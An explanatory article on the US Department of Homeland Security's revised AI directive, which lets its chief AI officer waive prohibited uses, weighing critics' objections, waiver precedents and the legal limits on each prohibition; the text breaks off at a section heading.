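# The Homeland Security AI policy that lets its chief AI officer waive prohibited uses

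## How Homeland Security sets rules for its own use of AI

Directive 139-08 is the internal policy that governs how the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) uses and buys artificial intelligence (AI). The department issued it on 15 January 2025 and revised it in September 2026. The revised text, Revision 01, keeps most of the original, including a list of AI uses prohibited for DHS staff. According to MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, a new clause lets the department's chief AI officer waive any requirement of the directive, including those prohibitions, if the waiver is consistent with law, regulation and government-wide policy.

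Congress created DHS through the Homeland Security Act of 2002, and the department opened the next year. It employs more than 271,000 people, according to its *2026 Statement of Regulatory Priorities* (2026), in jobs ranging from border and aviation security to emergency response and chemical plant inspection. Its agencies, which DHS calls components, do most of this work. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) polices the border and the ports of entry. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) finds, detains and deports people inside the country. The Transportation Security Administration screens airline passengers, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) responds to disasters. Other components include the Secret Service and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). DHS's public AI inventory of December 2024 listed 158 active applications, according to FedScoop's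 *New DHS AI directive sets prohibited uses, expands acquisition governance*.

### What a directive is

A directive is an order from the department's management to its own staff. Randolph Alles, then under secretary for management, signed the first version of Directive 139-08. The department can write, amend or withdraw a directive on its own authority, and can put it into force before anyone outside the department has read it. By contrast, a statute needs a vote in Congress, and a regulation, which can bind people outside government, normally goes through a published draft and a period of public comment.

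The policy nonetheless applies broadly within the department. According to FedScoop, the 2025 version covers the whole life of an AI system, from planning and design to purchase and daily operation, whether the work is done by DHS employees or by others on the department's behalf. The revised scope includes the department's intelligence offices and its national security systems, which are systems for intelligence, military or similar work. MeriTalk reported that only the Office of Inspector General, the department's internal watchdog, is not covered.

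Statutes, regulations and memoranda from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets AI rules for federal agencies, all rank above a directive. DHS cannot free itself from them by rewriting its own policy, and the waiver clause's condition about law, regulation and government-wide policy reflects this ranking. OMB's main memorandum on the subject, M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), is an instruction to other parts of government. OMB notes in a footnote that it creates no rights or obligations for the public.

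### From a policy statement to Revision 01

The department's AI rules began as a short set of principles in Policy Statement 139-06. Alejandro Mayorkas, secretary of homeland security under President Biden, created an AI task force in April 2023 and issued the policy it drafted that August. DHS announced the policy in September, along with a separate directive on face recognition. According to Nextgov's *DHS creates new chief of AI and unveils safety policies*, the principles followed an executive order on trustworthy AI that President Trump signed in December 2020.

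Under the policy statement, DHS would use AI only in ways consistent with the Constitution and other law, and only where it made the department's work more effective. The statement also made two commitments that later developed into the current prohibitions. DHS would not let AI make or support decisions based on "inappropriate consideration" of race, religion and similar characteristics, and it would not use AI to enable improper large-scale surveillance. According to HSToday, a homeland security news site, a working group that included the department's chief privacy officer and its officer for civil rights and civil liberties would advise components on risks and recommend a lasting policy to the secretary. A formal directive was due within 12 months.

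Replacing the policy statement took about 17 months. Alles signed its successor, Directive 139-08, on 15 January 2025, five days before Biden left office. FedScoop described the directive as a more thorough list of forbidden uses, with procedures for buying, testing and operating AI and for reporting incidents. Within weeks, the department's Inspector General published a review of how DHS governed its AI. The reviewers praised several steps, including the appointment of a chief AI officer, but identified 20 areas where the department needed to improve, according to Nextgov's *DHS must do more to appropriately govern AI, watchdog finds* (2025). The review probably came too soon after the directive to judge how it worked in practice. It is better evidence that much of the department's AI governance still existed mainly on paper when the administration changed.

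The new administration then replaced the government-wide rules that the department had based its policy on. On 3 April 2025 Russell Vought, the director of OMB, issued M-25-21 and rescinded the Biden-era memorandum on the same subject, M-24-10. OMB told agencies to remove "unnecessary and bureaucratic requirements" that slow the adoption of AI, but to keep safeguards for "high-impact" AI. It defined this as AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Directive 139-08, less than three months old, still used the older labels "safety-impacting" and "rights-impacting", and the new administration no longer favored some of its aims.

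OMB also gave agencies 270 days to write policies on generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code, as Gourley noted in *White House Orders Federal Agencies to Accelerate AI Adoption*. Counted from 3 April, that deadline fell on 29 December 2025. Agencies had to review their internal policies on information technology, data and cybersecurity by the same deadline and bring them into line with the memorandum where necessary, according to FedScoop's *Here are the agency officials leading AI deployment under Trump*. If Revision 01 was the department's response to that deadline, it came at least eight months late, though DHS may have met parts of the requirement in other documents.

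DHS issued Revision 01 in September 2026, and it took effect that month. The department released it to the public in early October without an announcement, so DHS staff were working under the new rules, including the waiver clause, before the public could read them. FedScoop covered the revision on 21 October in *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy*, and MeriTalk covered it on 22 October.

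An ICE spokesperson has already cited the revised text, telling FedScoop that the agency would check a contractor's use of "Super Intelligence" against Directive 139-08, Revision 01. Federal officials now use that term for AI under an executive order of 29 September 2026, and it covers the same technologies, as MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* explained.

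Apart from the waiver clause, most of the changes bring the department's rules into line with M-25-21 or the administration's wider priorities. DHS removed or edited passages on equity and underserved communities, and buyers of AI no longer have to assess its environmental efficiency and sustainability. They are to prefer AI developed or produced in the United States, as far as practicable and lawful. A new section on code sharing, which MeriTalk described in some detail, requires DHS to share its custom-built code and models across the government and, where practicable, to publish code as open source, with exceptions for legal limits and for risks to security or privacy. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told FedScoop that open-source release could be a real gain in transparency, but worried that one component would pick up a model that another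 had built and reviewed for a different mission, where the privacy analysis might have come out differently. Another new section places generative AI under the same prohibitions and risk management as other AI. The chief privacy officer's duty is now narrower and weaker. According to FedScoop, that officer once had to ensure that AI "does not erode" privacy protections and now has to ensure that it "complies" with them, which a tool can do while still leaving people with less privacy than before. Human oversight is now mandatory for high-impact AI; the 2025 version also explicitly required it for any AI used for significant or final agency decisions.

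### The chief AI officer

A federal agency's chief AI officer coordinates its use of AI, promotes innovation and manages risk, according to OMB guidance quoted in GovCIO Media & Research's *Who's in Charge of AI and SI at Top Federal Agencies*. The post has roots in the "responsible AI officials" of the first Trump administration. DHS named its first chief AI officer in September 2023, a few weeks before Biden's executive order on AI, which led to a requirement that agencies have one. OMB kept the requirement in M-25-21. Promoting AI can conflict with managing its risks, and in M-25-21 OMB leans toward promotion, describing an official who will "champion" the agency's AI goals. At DHS, the chief AI officer can now also waive the department's prohibitions on uses of AI.

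So far, the department's chief AI officer has also been its chief information officer (CIO), who runs its technology. Eric Hysen was already CIO when he became the first chief AI officer, and he kept both posts. The Future of Life Institute's *Chief AI Officer (CAIO)*, a profile from Hysen's time, placed the AI post within the CIO's office, where the department's 2025 budget had also set up a small office to support it. Antoine McCord, who joined DHS in March 2025, also held both posts, according to GovCIO Media & Research. FedScoop's *DHS CIO Antoine McCord to exit agency* reported that he directed the department's biometric identity office and served as acting chief information security officer as well. Holding both posts is common elsewhere in government but is not the rule. Of the 17 chief AI officers FedScoop identified in 2025, five were also CIOs.

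McCord left in August 2026, just before the revised directive took effect. Brian Cavanaugh, the under secretary for management, named Kyle Schutt acting CIO from 31 August. Schutt is a software engineer who helped develop WinRed, the Republican Party's fundraising platform. He then worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting body, until it dissolved in July 2026. His DOGE work included stints at DHS, FEMA and CISA, according to Jamison (2026), in *Kyle Schutt to Serve as Acting DHS Chief Information Officer*. According to Biometric Update's *DOGE technologist takes over DHS biometric identity office overseeing IDENT, HART*, Schutt also took over the biometric identity office and with it IDENT, the department's main biometric database, which supports immigration, border and law enforcement checks.

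It is not publicly known whether Schutt is also chief AI officer. In a roster updated on 19 October 2026, GovCIO Media & Research listed the DHS post as "Unknown" and said it was unclear whether the acting CIO also held it. The same roster lists "Unknown" for the Justice and Energy departments, among others. The White House no longer publishes the roster of chief AI officers that it kept under Biden, and the *Leadership & Members* page of the Chief AI Officers Council, the interagency body on which these officials sit, lists departments but not their officers. In 2025, DHS did not answer repeated requests from FedScoop to identify its officer.

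The precedent of Hysen and McCord makes Schutt the most likely chief AI officer, but this is an inference from two cases. If it is correct, the official who runs the department's technology, including its largest store of fingerprints and faces, can also waive the department's AI rules. Otherwise, that power belongs either to someone DHS has not named or to a post that was vacant when the revision took effect.

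## What the waiver clause says and why it is disputed

A new section of the revised directive, on approvals and waivers, lets whoever is chief AI officer waive "any requirement of this Directive and implementing policy". The text MeriTalk quoted expressly includes the prohibited uses, so the scope of the clause is clear. FedScoop quoted one of the conditions on this power, but MeriTalk paraphrased the others, so their finer points depend on a reporter's summary.

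### Scope and conditions

Much of Directive 139-08 sets out duties, such as testing AI products and keeping people in charge of high-impact uses. The directive also lists things that staff may not do with AI. The waiver clause covers both the duties and the prohibitions, as well as "implementing policy", presumably the more detailed rules that DHS writes to carry out the directive. A prohibition repeated in a handbook could therefore be waived as easily as the original.

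Before granting a waiver, the officer must coordinate with relevant officials, consider the circumstances, and document the technical and operational reasons for the exception. The waiver must also be consistent with law, regulation and government-wide policy. Only this last condition limits which waivers the officer can grant. The others are procedural, so the officer can satisfy them even if the documented reasons are weak.

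Some other federal waiver rules are stricter. OMB allows waivers of its safeguards for high-impact AI only when compliance would raise the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The *U.S. Department of Transportation Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026) requires any part of the department seeking a waiver to have a "compelling business reason" and to propose a waiver period and milestones for coming into compliance. Both tests are imprecise, but a reviewer can check a waiver decision against them. DHS's clause, as MeriTalk summarized it, has no such test.

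The reasons the officer has to record are also one-sided. They are technical and operational, so they explain why the department wants an exception but need not address the people the prohibition protects. For high-impact AI, M-25-21 requires a separate impact assessment that covers privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, which should fill some of that gap.

The section on approvals and waivers also lets the chief AI officer, along with designated officials in the components and the intelligence offices, approve AI uses as necessary. They may also require the retirement of uses that violate the directive or its implementing policy. MeriTalk described the waiver power, by contrast, as the chief AI officer's. On that reading, a component such as ICE could approve a tool but could not waive a prohibition for itself, which gives some protection.

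A waiver would, however, weaken the power to retire tools. Once the chief AI officer waives a prohibition for a particular tool, the tool no longer violates the directive in that respect. A component official who wanted to shut it down would need some other ground for doing so.

### The critics' objections

Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology told FedScoop, "A rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule." He said the clause lacks independent review by the privacy or civil rights offices, notice to Congress or the public, and an expiration date.

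The conditions that MeriTalk reported include none of these. Without an end date, a waiver for an emergency could outlast both the emergency and the officer who signed it. A new chief AI officer would inherit any open waivers and would have to think of revisiting them.

Bowman's point about notice needs a small qualification because OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* requires agencies to report waivers of the safeguards in M-25-21. OMB, at least, should therefore learn of a DHS waiver that also set aside one of those safeguards. But if DHS waived only a prohibition that exists solely in its own directive, the reporting requirement would not apply.

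Rachel Levinson-Waldman directs the liberty and national security program at the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. She told FedScoop that the clause is "a loophole big enough to drive a truck through", even with its seemingly strongest condition, the one about law, regulation and government-wide policy. She thinks any competent chief AI officer could write a justification that explained away a conflict with other policies.

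Levinson-Waldman is probably too pessimistic where the outside rule is specific. M-25-21, for example, requires agencies to stop using high-impact AI that does not meet the minimum practices, and a requirement that specific is hard to get around. But where government-wide policy is vague, the officer is the first to decide what it means. Where it does not address a subject, the officer has no conflict to explain away and would not need the ingenuity that Levinson-Waldman expects.

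The department's recent record also raises the worry that officials may write down very little. DHS updated its AI inventory in July 2026. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* reported that CBP had reclassified an identity tool for travelers as not high-impact without giving a reason, and had deleted the risk management information it had entered earlier. DHS did explain another downgrade in the same update, for a tool that searches visa applicants' data. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026), in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, argued more broadly that DHS and ICE had failed to meet even the minimal transparency standards that the Trump administration set for AI. Classifying a tool differs from waiving a prohibition, and CBP may have an unpublished explanation. But the waiver clause relies heavily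 on written reasons as a check, and DHS has not supplied such reasons consistently.

### The practical case for the power

DHS does not appear to have explained publicly why it wanted the waiver power. Neither FedScoop nor MeriTalk reported any comment from the department on the clause, or any waiver granted under it. The one official statement in FedScoop's article came from ICE and concerned a contractor's use of AI. A reasonable defense of the clause is possible, but it has to draw on OMB's policy and administrative law instead.

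Speed is the most obvious reason to allow waivers. In M-25-21, OMB told agencies to let their heads delegate the acceptance of risk, so that "swift action is possible with sufficient guardrails in place". It wanted trained and accountable officials to make these decisions at the lowest appropriate level. In a statement that the White House (2025) published with the new policy, Greg Barbaccia of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer blamed agencies' slow adoption of AI largely on "unnecessary bureaucracy" and outdated procurement. Amending a directive is slower than granting a waiver. The first revision of Directive 139-08 came 20 months after the original.

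Suppose that after a hurricane, automated accounts flood FEMA with fake applications for aid, and the agency wants software to reject obvious duplicates without a person checking each one. The directive forbids staff to deny government benefits based on AI output alone, but genuine applicants would wait for money while FEMA staff sorted through the fakes. A waiver for that one disaster, with quick human review for anyone who objected, might be sensible if it also met OMB's rules.

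A formal waiver also has an advantage over informal evasion. Officials who face an absolute ban and an urgent need may persuade themselves that the ban does not apply, particularly when it depends on a word like "improper". To ask for a waiver, they have to admit that the ban applies. A particular official then has to decide and record the reasons, and an investigator can later ask for the record. This seems the best argument for the clause, though it holds only if officials write a serious explanation and keep it.

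The Biden administration's AI memorandum, M-24-10, also had clear waiver processes, as the Federation of American Scientists noted. At the end of its first year under that memorandum, DHS (2024) reported that it had needed no waivers for any deployed AI. Of 29 deployed uses that affected safety or rights, 24 already complied with the required practices, and OMB had approved short extensions for the other five. Supporters of the new clause can cite this record to show that a department can hold a waiver power without using it, while critics can reply that DHS managed with temporary extensions. The waivers under M-24-10 concerned required safeguards, whereas the new clause also covers outright prohibitions.

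### The safety valve argument

Courts and scholars have developed a more general argument for waivers. An influential statement of it is *Wait Radio v. Federal Communications Commission* (1969), decided by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court. WAIT, a Chicago radio station, had to go off the air at sunset because it shared its frequency with stations in Texas. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) kept that frequency clear at night so that the Texas signal could reach thinly populated areas with no local radio. WAIT asked for a waiver and proposed an antenna that would beam its signal away from those areas. The FCC returned the application as unacceptable, in part because the plan would break the rules. The court pointed out that every waiver request proposes to break a rule. It sent the case back for a proper explanation but did not order the FCC to grant the waiver.

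Judge Leventhal, writing for the majority, reasoned that an agency's freedom to govern by general rules is closely linked to having a "safety valve" for special circumstances. A rule that usually serves the public interest may not do so in an unusual case. If the agency can handle that case separately, it can enforce the rule more strictly everywhere else. Leventhal thought general rules with limited exceptions were "the very stuff of the rule of law". On this view, Bowman's line about the off switch goes too far.

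But the D.C. Circuit also said that an agency should not tolerate the "evisceration of a rule by waivers" and may not grant them out of "unbridled discretion or whim". It should follow a relevant standard, which it can express in published decisions or, better, in a rule. Neither press account of DHS's clause mentions such a standard or a duty to publish decisions. Bowman's list of missing safeguards is a much better argument than his slogan, because most of the list resembles what the court wanted.

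The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises federal agencies on procedure, reached similar views decades later. In *Regulatory Waivers and Exemptions* (2017), it encouraged agencies to consider setting standards for waivers and seeking public comment on both the standards and individual waivers. The Regulatory Review's *How Agencies Should Use Waivers and Exemptions*, which explains the recommendations, added that agencies should clearly announce in advance how long a waiver will last. These are suggestions, and ACUS allowed for practical and legal limits such as privacy. A security agency could reasonably withhold some details, but it would have more trouble justifying a waiver with no end date.

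In "In Defense of Big Waiver", a 2013 *Columbia Law Review* article, David Barron and Todd Rakoff made a more ambitious case, defending laws that let an agency set aside requirements Congress itself wrote. Yair Sagy's rejoinder, "A Better Defense of Big Waiver", offered a different defense. A department's power to waive its own internal policy looks modest next to a power to waive a statute. However, DHS chose both the requirements in its policy and the power to waive them, whereas Congress made both choices in the laws these articles defend.

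DHS could reply that because it wrote the prohibitions, it could delete them, and suspending one in a single case is a smaller step. This is a good defense of its authority, but a waiver needs only the chief AI officer's approval and leaves the published prohibition unchanged. An amendment would presumably need an official of similar rank to the under secretary for management, who signed the 2025 version of the directive. Outsiders could also see what had changed, as reporters did by comparing versions after the quiet release of Revision 01.

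### From procedural duties to prohibitions

Agencies can and do waive prohibitions as well as procedural duties, and the safety valve argument applies to both, although the stakes differ. The rule in *WAIT Radio* was a ban on broadcasting at night. The FCC also gave Fox a temporary waiver from a rule that prohibited common ownership of a television station and a newspaper in the same market, which led to the court challenge reported at *807 F.2d 1038*.

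The comparison with DHS is weaker on who asks for the waiver and who decides. WAIT was a private company asking a regulator to relax a rule, and other broadcasters intervened in the court case. The record included figures on the harm, and Judge Danaher's dissent cited interference across an area of some 70,700 square miles with more than two million people. DHS's prohibitions restrain DHS itself, so when a component wants a waiver, one part of the department asks another. The people whom the tool would monitor or profile probably never learn of the request, so they have no chance to put their own figures on the record. ACUS likewise limited its recommendation to waivers for regulated parties, so neither precedent was designed for an agency waiving restrictions on its own conduct.

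The wording of the prohibitions makes the waiver clause even harder to defend. The directive forbids large-scale surveillance that is "unlawful or improper", FedScoop reported in 2025. Since a waiver cannot authorize unlawful surveillance and is unnecessary when surveillance is both lawful and proper, the clause could only permit surveillance that is lawful but improper. It is hard to think of a case in which the department should knowingly authorize that. The officer might instead use a waiver to avoid deciding whether a program is improper, which would be convenient for the department but would bypass the judgment that the prohibition requires.

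The safety valve argument is stronger for the ban on relying solely on AI for arrests, searches, civil penalties and denials of benefits. That ban has no such qualifier, and it could apply to a case like the flood of fake aid applications. But DHS can sometimes fix the rule instead. Revision 01 clarifies that using AI for support work such as translation or transcription does not count as relying on it as the sole basis for a decision, according to MeriTalk. That change resolves a predictable problem for everyone, in text the public can read. A waiver makes more sense for an urgent problem that is unlikely to recur, but the clause as reported is not limited to such cases and would also allow a standing exception for a permanent program.

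### Whether coordination amounts to independent review

DHS could answer Bowman by pointing to the duty to coordinate with relevant officials. The wording resembles M-25-21, under which a chief AI officer also grants waivers "in coordination with other relevant officials". Lawyers or privacy staff who see a proposed waiver may spot a legal problem or persuade the officer to narrow it.

Coordination differs from independent review, and OMB treats the two separately in the same memorandum. Before an agency deploys high-impact AI, someone in the agency who had no part in developing it must review the impact assessment. The reviewer's comments go into the file and to the official who accepts the risk. That official can still go ahead, so this is a fairly weak form of independence, but it leaves a record of any disagreement, which coordination need not do.

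The coordination requirement also does not specify which officials must take part. "Relevant officials" could include the chief privacy officer and the civil rights office, or it could mean the component that wants the waiver and the engineers who run the tool. DOT's policy is more specific and assigns the review of waivers to the department's privacy, security and legal officials as well as its AI officer. Even that policy favors approval, since the AI officer has to justify a refusal but the policy does not expressly require reasons for a grant. DHS separated the role of requesting an exception from that of deciding on it in its order barring federal civilian agencies from using products of the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek. Under that order, CISA decides on other agencies' requests, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products*.

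The chief AI officer's other duties could also create a conflict of interest. ExecutiveGov reported that, under the 2025 directive, the officer both led oversight of AI and set the priorities for deploying it. An officer who is also chief information officer, as Hysen and McCord were, might have to decide whether to grant a waiver for a system their own staff runs. Consulting colleagues would not remove that conflict, particularly if they report to the officer.

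DHS could add a stronger check by sending every proposed waiver of a prohibition to its AI governance board and recording any dissent. M-25-21 already requires large agencies to have such a board, chaired by an official at the deputy secretary level, with the chief AI officer as vice-chair. Its members must include people responsible for legal advice, privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. In an emergency, the chief AI officer could grant a waiver for a few weeks while the board considered it. Insiders would still review the waivers, and the process would take some time, but it would meet part of Bowman's objection and keep most of the speed that OMB wants.

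## Which prohibitions a waiver could lift

According to FedScoop, the 2025 version of Directive 139-08 barred DHS staff from six uses of AI. They could not rely on AI output as the sole basis for enforcement actions or denials of benefits, or make decisions based on unlawful or improper consideration of race, religion and other traits. They also could not use AI for improper profiling or for unlawful or improper large-scale monitoring, share data with third parties for forbidden purposes, or use AI in any other way that broke law or policy. Press accounts of the 2026 revision give new wording only for the bans on sole reliance and monitoring, but FedScoop described the revised directive as mostly in line with the old one.

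As with surveillance, a waiver of any of these bans can lift only the restrictions that the directive adds to outside rules. Where a ban covers "unlawful or improper" conduct, a waiver can therefore lift only the "improper" part. Courts usually presume that each word in a rule adds something to its meaning, and on that principle "improper" should cover some conduct that the law allows.

The distinction between the department's own limits and those set by law is an inference from the policy's text, because DHS does not appear to have published a legal reading of the waiver clause. Neither Bowman nor Levinson-Waldman drew this distinction in their comments to FedScoop. Bowman's remark about an off switch is accurate for the department's own limits but too broad for those set by law. Levinson-Waldman's objection is more consistent with the distinction, since she did not suggest that the officer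 could waive a law.

### AI output as the sole basis for a decision

The ban on sole reliance does not contain the word "improper". According to MeriTalk, the revised version covers arrests, searches, seizures, civil enforcement penalties and denials of government benefits. CDO Magazine's *6 AI Uses Prohibited for Homeland Security Employees* (2025) listed citations, fines and injunctions as further examples under the original text. The main law governing arrests and searches is the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches and seizures and generally requires probable cause for an arrest.

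The closest precedent is a lawsuit over ICE's use of databases. Gerardo Gonzalez, a US citizen, was in custody in Los Angeles on state charges when an ICE agent ran his name through several databases. One wrongly gave his birthplace as Mexico because of a police officer's mistake on his booking record, and two others had no record of him entering or living in the country legally. The agent issued a detainer, a request that a jail hold someone for ICE for up to 48 hours, not counting weekends and holidays. Gonzalez sued on behalf of everyone in the area whom ICE treated this way.

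The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California (2019) considered whether ICE could base a detainer only on biometric confirmation of identity and database checks. It found the databases too unreliable and in 2020 barred ICE from relying solely on them, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Gonzalez v. U.S. Immigration and Customs Enforcement*. The Ninth Circuit reversed that order the same year in *Gerardo Gonzalez v. Ice*. The judges said the government may use a database to establish probable cause, but if it uses nothing else, the detention's legality depends entirely on the database's reliability. They sent the case back partly because the trial judge had assessed only six of the 16 databases he had identified.

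If courts applied the same reasoning to AI, the Fourth Amendment would rule out an arrest based on an unreliable face match but might allow one based on a match from a system that was very rarely wrong. The directive forbids both, so a waiver could lift the ban for any system reliable enough to satisfy a court. Judges might demand more of a face match, which is an estimate, than of a database, which stores facts that someone recorded. But the decision gives little support to the idea that the Constitution already requires a human reason for every arrest.

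The law does require some human review afterward. The Ninth Circuit also held that ICE cannot keep holding someone on a detainer unless a neutral magistrate promptly decides whether there is probable cause. The case ended in a five-year settlement that took effect on 4 March 2025. It bars ICE from issuing certain detainers unless the agency sets up a neutral review of probable cause, according to the National Immigrant Justice Center, a legal aid group. The settlement covers 42 states and territories, according to the Immigrant Legal Resource Center's *Stop Illegal ICE Detainers*. Waiving an internal directive could not release ICE from a court-approved settlement.

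For fines and benefits, the main protection is due process, the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of fair procedure, which generally entitles people to notice and a chance to respond. The Privacy Act, a 1974 law on federal records about individuals, also requires that records an agency uses to make a decision about someone be accurate and complete enough to ensure fairness. Law enforcement agencies can exempt many of their systems from that requirement. When agencies compare computer records to check eligibility for federal benefits, people must also be able to contest the accuracy of the information, as the Congressional Research Service's *Computer Matching and Privacy Protection* explained.

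These laws help people challenge a wrong decision, but they contain no general requirement that a person make the decision. That requirement comes mainly from the directive, so waiving the sole-basis ban would probably remove more protection than waiving any other prohibition.

### How much human involvement the ban requires

Read literally, the ban on sole reliance is easy to satisfy, because an officer needs only one reason for an arrest besides the AI output. CBP seems to apply a more demanding version to Clearview AI, a face search tool that draws on more than 60 billion publicly available images. CBP stated in its inventory entry, quoted in FedScoop's *CBP to strengthen ‘tactical targeting,’ ‘counter-network analysis’ with Clearview AI*, that it takes no enforcement action based solely on the tool's leads and thoroughly investigates every potential identification.

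In a weaker version, an officer would look at the match, agree with it and make the arrest. It is unclear whether the officer's agreement counts as a separate basis, and neither press account of the revision mentions a test for it. Just Security's *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow*, an early 2025 analysis of the department's AI inventory, pointed out that people tend to defer to automated outputs. A quick human check may therefore satisfy the wording of the ban without catching many errors.

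The threshold for high-impact AI is lower than the threshold for the ban on sole reliance. A use qualifies when AI output is "a principal basis" for a significant decision, so a face match that was one of two main reasons for an arrest would be high-impact without breaching the ban. If the officer waived the ban and allowed AI to be the only basis for an arrest, OMB's safeguards for high-impact AI would still apply unless someone separately waived them, because the only basis for a decision is also a principal basis.

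Revision 01 already narrows the ban without a waiver by stating that support work such as translation and transcription is not sole reliance. Suppose an officer uses a translation app to ask a driver about their immigration status, the app mistranslates the answer, and the officer arrests the driver because of it. The arrest would formally rest on the driver's answer, even though the AI made the error. Just Security raised a similar concern about a real-time translation tool that ICE was developing. DHS had decided that the tool did not affect rights, but agents would probably use it to explain people's rights to them and tell them about deadlines they must not miss.

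There is still a good reason for the new statement. Without it, an investigator whose only evidence was a letter in a foreign language might have been unable to act on a machine translation, even an accurate one. A better version would have required a human translator to check any passage on which an arrest depended. The text, as MeriTalk described it, has no such condition.

### Race, religion and other traits

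The department's 2023 policy statement, as quoted in HS Today's *CIO Hysen Named First DHS Chief AI Officer*, banned "inappropriate consideration" of people's age, disability or medical condition, their race, ethnicity, nationality or national origin, their religion, and their gender, gender identity or sexual orientation. The 2025 directive added emotional state and predictions of future behavior. It also changed the wording to "unlawful or improper consideration", which made the ban's overlap with existing law explicit.

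The main legal limit on a waiver is equal protection, which binds federal agencies through the Fifth Amendment. Courts apply it most strictly to distinctions by race and much less strictly to distinctions by age. Immigration law already treats people differently by nationality, for instance in visa requirements. A waiver could therefore permit some distinctions by age or nationality, but very few by race.

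Even for race and ethnicity, the law does not forbid everything the directive could prohibit. In *United States v. Brignoni-Ponce* (1975), the Supreme Court held that officers near the Mexican border could treat apparent Mexican ancestry as one relevant factor in stopping a car, but could not rely on it alone. DHS could reasonably decide that building this factor into software that ranks thousands of cars for inspection is improper. The directive would then prohibit software from using a factor that an individual officer may lawfully consider, and a waiver could permit that use. A court might still strike the software down, because a rule applied to every car looks much more like a racial classification than one officer's observation does.

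A separate prohibition covers improperly profiling, targeting or discriminating against people on the same grounds, and the legal analysis is much the same. According to CDO Magazine, it also covers doing so in retaliation for the exercise of constitutional rights. Waiving that part would change almost nothing, because the First Amendment already forbids the government to punish people for protected speech.

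The Privacy Act backs this up by barring agencies from keeping records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights. But the act allows such records when they are pertinent to an authorized law enforcement activity, and it protects only citizens and permanent residents. A foreign student who posts about politics has no protection under it. It is also disputed how far the First Amendment protects noncitizens from deportation over their speech, so the reprisal ban could matter more to that student than to a citizen. But because the ban refers to constitutional rights, whether it covers the student may depend on how that dispute is resolved.

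This ban has some practical importance because of DHS's intelligence office. Just Security described the office as having a troubled history of targeting Americans' political expression, and said it may already be using AI to analyze their social media posts. The directive's prohibitions apply to the office and are especially useful there because the office does not have to list its AI tools in the public inventory.

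### Large-scale monitoring and predictions of behavior

The Fourth Amendment also limits surveillance, and the Supreme Court recently strengthened that protection. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), it held that police conduct a search when they obtain days or months of a suspect's location records from a phone company. On 29 June 2026, in *Chatrie v. United States*, it applied the same protection to a few hours of location data from a smartphone software company (UNC School of Government, *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search*, 2026). Police now generally need a warrant for such data. The Court left lower courts to decide whether the warrant in *Chatrie* was specific enough and supported by probable cause, according to a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, *Supreme Court Geofence Ruling Expands Constitutional Privacy Protection for Electronic Records*.

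A waiver could not let ICE feed phone records into an AI system if ICE needed a warrant for them and had none. But *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* both concerned data that police had obtained from a company through legal process, while much of the data DHS analyzes is publicly posted or sold by brokers. Just Security reported that CBP had used Fivecast ONYX, a commercial tool that searches large amounts of such data to identify people and assess how closely they are connected. The Privacy Act imposes some duties on programs of this kind, such as publishing a notice of each new system of records and keeping only information that is relevant and necessary to the agency's purpose. These duties still allow lawful monitoring on a very large scale, and the word "improper" may be the most important limit on it. ICE's recent contract for monitoring up to a million people would be an obvious test of that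 limit.

Judging by press reports, the wording of this ban has changed more than that of the others. In 2023 and 2025 it covered "systemic, indiscriminate, or large-scale" monitoring. FedScoop quotes the 2026 text as covering "systemic or large-scale" monitoring, so the ban no longer includes "indiscriminate" if the quotation is complete. The change probably makes little practical difference, since indiscriminate surveillance is usually large-scale too. But a camera that scanned every face at a single bus stop for an afternoon would be indiscriminate without clearly being systemic or large-scale.

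DHS also moved, or perhaps copied, the language on predictions. In 2025, emotional state and predictions of future behavior were on the list of traits that staff could not improperly consider. The 2026 monitoring ban includes "predictions of emotional state or future behavior." This could strengthen the protection, because the ban now seems to cover making an improper prediction as well as acting on one. But it could also weaken the protection if DHS deleted the two items from the list of traits, because the bans on improper decisions and profiling would no longer mention them. Neither FedScoop nor MeriTalk reported whether DHS deleted them.

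Under either version, how much the ban on predictions prohibits depends on the word "improper". ICE was already predicting behavior when DHS wrote the 2025 directive. Its Hurricane Score estimates how likely a noncitizen under its supervision is to abscond, and a higher score leads to more intensive case management, according to Just Security. A ban on all predictions of future behavior would have prohibited that tool. DHS evidently regards some predictions as proper and does not need a waiver for those.

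### Data sharing and the catch-all ban

The remaining two prohibitions mostly refer to other rules. One forbids sharing DHS data or AI outputs with third parties for uses that would violate the law or other government or department policies. The main law is again the Privacy Act, which bars an agency from disclosing a person's record without their written consent unless an exception applies. The exceptions are broad and include "routine use", meaning a use compatible with the purpose for which the agency collected the record, and law enforcement activity by another agency whose head asks for the record in writing.

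As reported, the directive goes further than the Privacy Act because it is not limited to data about citizens and permanent residents, and because its limits depend on what the recipient will do with the data. Suppose a county sheriff wanted DHS's face matches for a purpose that state law allowed but DHS policy did not. The directive would forbid staff to share them, but a waiver could allow it if no law or government-wide policy prohibited it. Noncitizens outside the Privacy Act could then lose a real protection.

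The final prohibition covers any other use of AI that violates the law or other government or department policies. Waiving it would accomplish very little, because the waiver clause covers only Directive 139-08 and the policy that implements it. The law, government-wide policy and other DHS policies would still apply. If a separate DHS privacy policy prohibited a tool, for example, the chief AI officer could waive the directive's prohibition, but using the tool would still violate the privacy policy unless the official responsible for that policy agreed to an exception.

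### Whether "improper" prohibited much before

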